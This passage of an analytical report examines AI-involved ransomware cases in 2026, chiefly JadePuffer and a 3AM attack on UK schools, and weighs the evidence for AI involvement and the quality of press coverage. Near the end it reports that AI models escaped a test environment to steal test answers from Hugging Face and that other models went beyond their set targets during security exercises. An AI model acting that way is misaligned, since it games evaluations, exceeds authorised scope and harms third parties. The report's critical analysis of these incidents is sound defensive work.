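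In the release, NCC Group also attributed July's rise in ransomware partly to "advancements in AI", with JadePuffer as its only example. A single known attacker can't explain a rise to 894 cases, and JadePuffer probably wasn't included in that figure, which counts victim listings. NCC Group was more sceptical of a new gang's claims than of Sysdig's claim about an AI, cautioning that the gang, CRPxO, might be exaggerating when it claimed 36 victims.

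Repetition also made Clark's cost estimate look better supported. Campus Technology attributed the estimate, $75,000 to $500,000, to "the company", which in context means NCC Group. A reader of both articles could easily think that two companies had calculated the same range.

NCC Group and ZeroFox disagreed about what the attacker wanted. NCC Group's researchers thought the activity might have been a proof of concept, and the press release suggested that such attacks were meant more to show what the technology could do than to make money. ZeroFox thought the second attack had turned a proof of concept into "an active campaign". The ransom notes support ZeroFox's view, though neither company had evidence that anyone had paid.

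The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast was more balanced in its show notes. It called JadePuffer only "one of the first" cases and acknowledged the person behind the agent, promising to discuss how Sysdig identified "the direction of a threat actor".

### The 3AM attack on a British school estate

Bitdefender, a Romanian security company, published the next detailed case on 3 November. An affiliate of 3AM, a ransomware-as-a-service group, had attacked linked schools in the UK between 10 and 19 September. Coker (2026) reports in *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise* that the attacker stole 40 finance-related files, reached 50 machines and encrypted 37 of them. Bitdefender couldn't find out how the attacker first got in.

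Baciu divides attacks involving AI into three kinds. In an "AI-generated" attack, a model writes the malware. In an "AI-assisted" attack, people build the tools with AI's help. In an "AI-operated" attack, the AI chooses and writes the commands during the intrusion. He called the 3AM case a hybrid because a person seemed to have done some of the work at the keyboard and an AI agent the rest.

Baciu's main evidence is the timing of the commands. On 13 September, the attacker ran a command, repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later, made one small change 49 seconds after that, and switched to a different tool 47 seconds later. A person would normally need longer to rewrite a command than to repeat it. Over nine retries, the delay stayed between 40 and 101 seconds regardless of how much the command changed. Before that, simpler commands had arrived two to sixteen minutes apart, which Baciu thought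 was the pace of someone reading the results and deciding what to do.

Baciu inferred from this that a person chose each task and a model handled the retries. He also found mistakes typical of an LLM, such as a request to the schools' backup software that didn't match the manufacturer's documentation. He thought the clearest example of this division of labour was how the attacker connected the schools' separate networks. That work is repetitive and one wrong setting stops everything, so it suits a model that can read an error and try again. Baciu labelled this reading "interpretation and not a finding".

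| | JadePuffer, first attack | JadePuffer, second attack | 3AM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between attempts | 11 to 19 seconds in the login repair | 22 seconds to 2 minutes 24 seconds | 40 to 101 seconds |
| Response to planted text | Reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Slower commands that suggest a person | None reported | None reported | Yes, 2 to 16 minutes apart |
| Damage | Encrypted records and deleted databases | Attempted encryption, result unpublished | 37 machines encrypted |

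Sysdig has better evidence than Bitdefender that an LLM was reading and responding to what it found, because Sysdig tested the intruder with planted text. The intruder's fastest corrections in Sysdig's case also left less time for a person to copy text to and from a chatbot. Bitdefender can better show where the human's work stopped and the model's began, because it could compare fast and slow activity within a single attack, which Sysdig's Clark did not do.

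Baciu was more open than Clark about the limits of his evidence. He wrote that Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's machine and couldn't tell which model was involved, or "even whether a person was copying and pasting instructions and results". The same doubt applies less strongly to Clark's first report, but Clark didn't raise it.

The 3AM attack also took nine days. A model may have shortened some steps, but the schools' defenders had far more time than the predictions of attacks lasting seconds implied. Bitdefender's recommendations were mostly familiar, including protecting backup systems and putting security software on every machine. Its researchers wrote that nothing in the approach "needed skill or spend that these attackers did not already have". The case supports the view that AI makes existing criminals more efficient, but offers little evidence that it brings in beginners.

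### How reporters described the hybrid attack

Headlines about 3AM were more restrained than those about JadePuffer. Ahmed (2026) included the doubt about AI's role in the headline, *3AM Ransomware Hits 37 UK School Systems in Suspected AI-Assisted Attack*, although "37 UK School Systems" could be misread as 37 schools. Ofonagoro (2026), in *37 Machines Encrypted in UK School AI-assisted Ransomware Attack*, left the doubt to the summary, which mentions "signs of possible AI use". Both headlines use the term "AI-assisted", which Baciu reserves for attacks in which people use AI to build their tools.

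In Germany, Ladner's (2026) *Kriminelle Mensch-Maschine-Teamarbeit bei Ransomware-Attacke auf Schule in Großbritannien* described criminal teamwork between human and machine, which is close to Baciu's account. ITPro used the strongest wording. Its summary of Woollacott's (2026) story, *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities after attacks*, referred to "AI-automated attacks" but still attributed them to "hackers".

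None of these headlines or summaries claims that an AI acted alone. Reporters may have learned from the July coverage, but Bitdefender had also made accurate reporting easier. Baciu mentions a human operator in his first sentence, while the introduction to Sysdig's first JadePuffer report refers to a "fully automated campaign". Bitdefender also claimed a first only among cases it had investigated or documented itself.

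### Other cases and predictions

By 7 August, ZeroFox had found no complete kit for agent-run ransomware on the criminal markets it monitors, and no other group copying JadePuffer. Criminals were mostly buying chatbots without safeguards, for about $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access, and stolen accounts for ordinary AI services. The NCSC's report on attackers using ready-made agent frameworks came more than three months later.

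ZeroFox predicted that the next agentic ransomware campaign would probably come from an unknown or little-respected group. It expected established gangs to use AI for parts of an attack while people kept control of deployment and negotiation. The 3AM case fits the second prediction better, because the group's ransomware had been around since 2023 and its affiliate used a model mainly for repetitive work.

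ZeroFox also mentioned Sicarii, a 2026 ransomware program that reportedly contained an encryption bug introduced by AI. Victims couldn't recover their files even with a decryption program. JadePuffer's first attack had a similar outcome, but Sicarii is a case of AI writing faulty ransomware, not of an agent carrying out an intrusion.

Some of the summer's most autonomous intrusions involved no extortion. CERT-EU's August brief describes OpenAI models that escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. It also lists three incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models got into real organisations' systems during security exercises. By these accounts, the models went beyond the targets people had set for them, whereas a human had chosen JadePuffer's victim. These incidents weaken the argument that selecting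 a target will always require a person.

In October, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* included a warning from a former White House cyber chief that autonomous attacks were "already here". The 84% figure doesn't show how many attacks an agent carried out, because an attack can be "linked" to AI if a criminal used a chatbot to write one email.

ZeroFox argued that publicly known cases probably understate what criminals can do. Inexperienced attackers make mistakes that researchers notice, while capable gangs have good reason to keep their tools private. The argument is plausible and would help explain why the best-known case involved a lost key and a reused email address. But it is hard to test, because criminal forums would be just as quiet if established gangs weren't using such agents at all.
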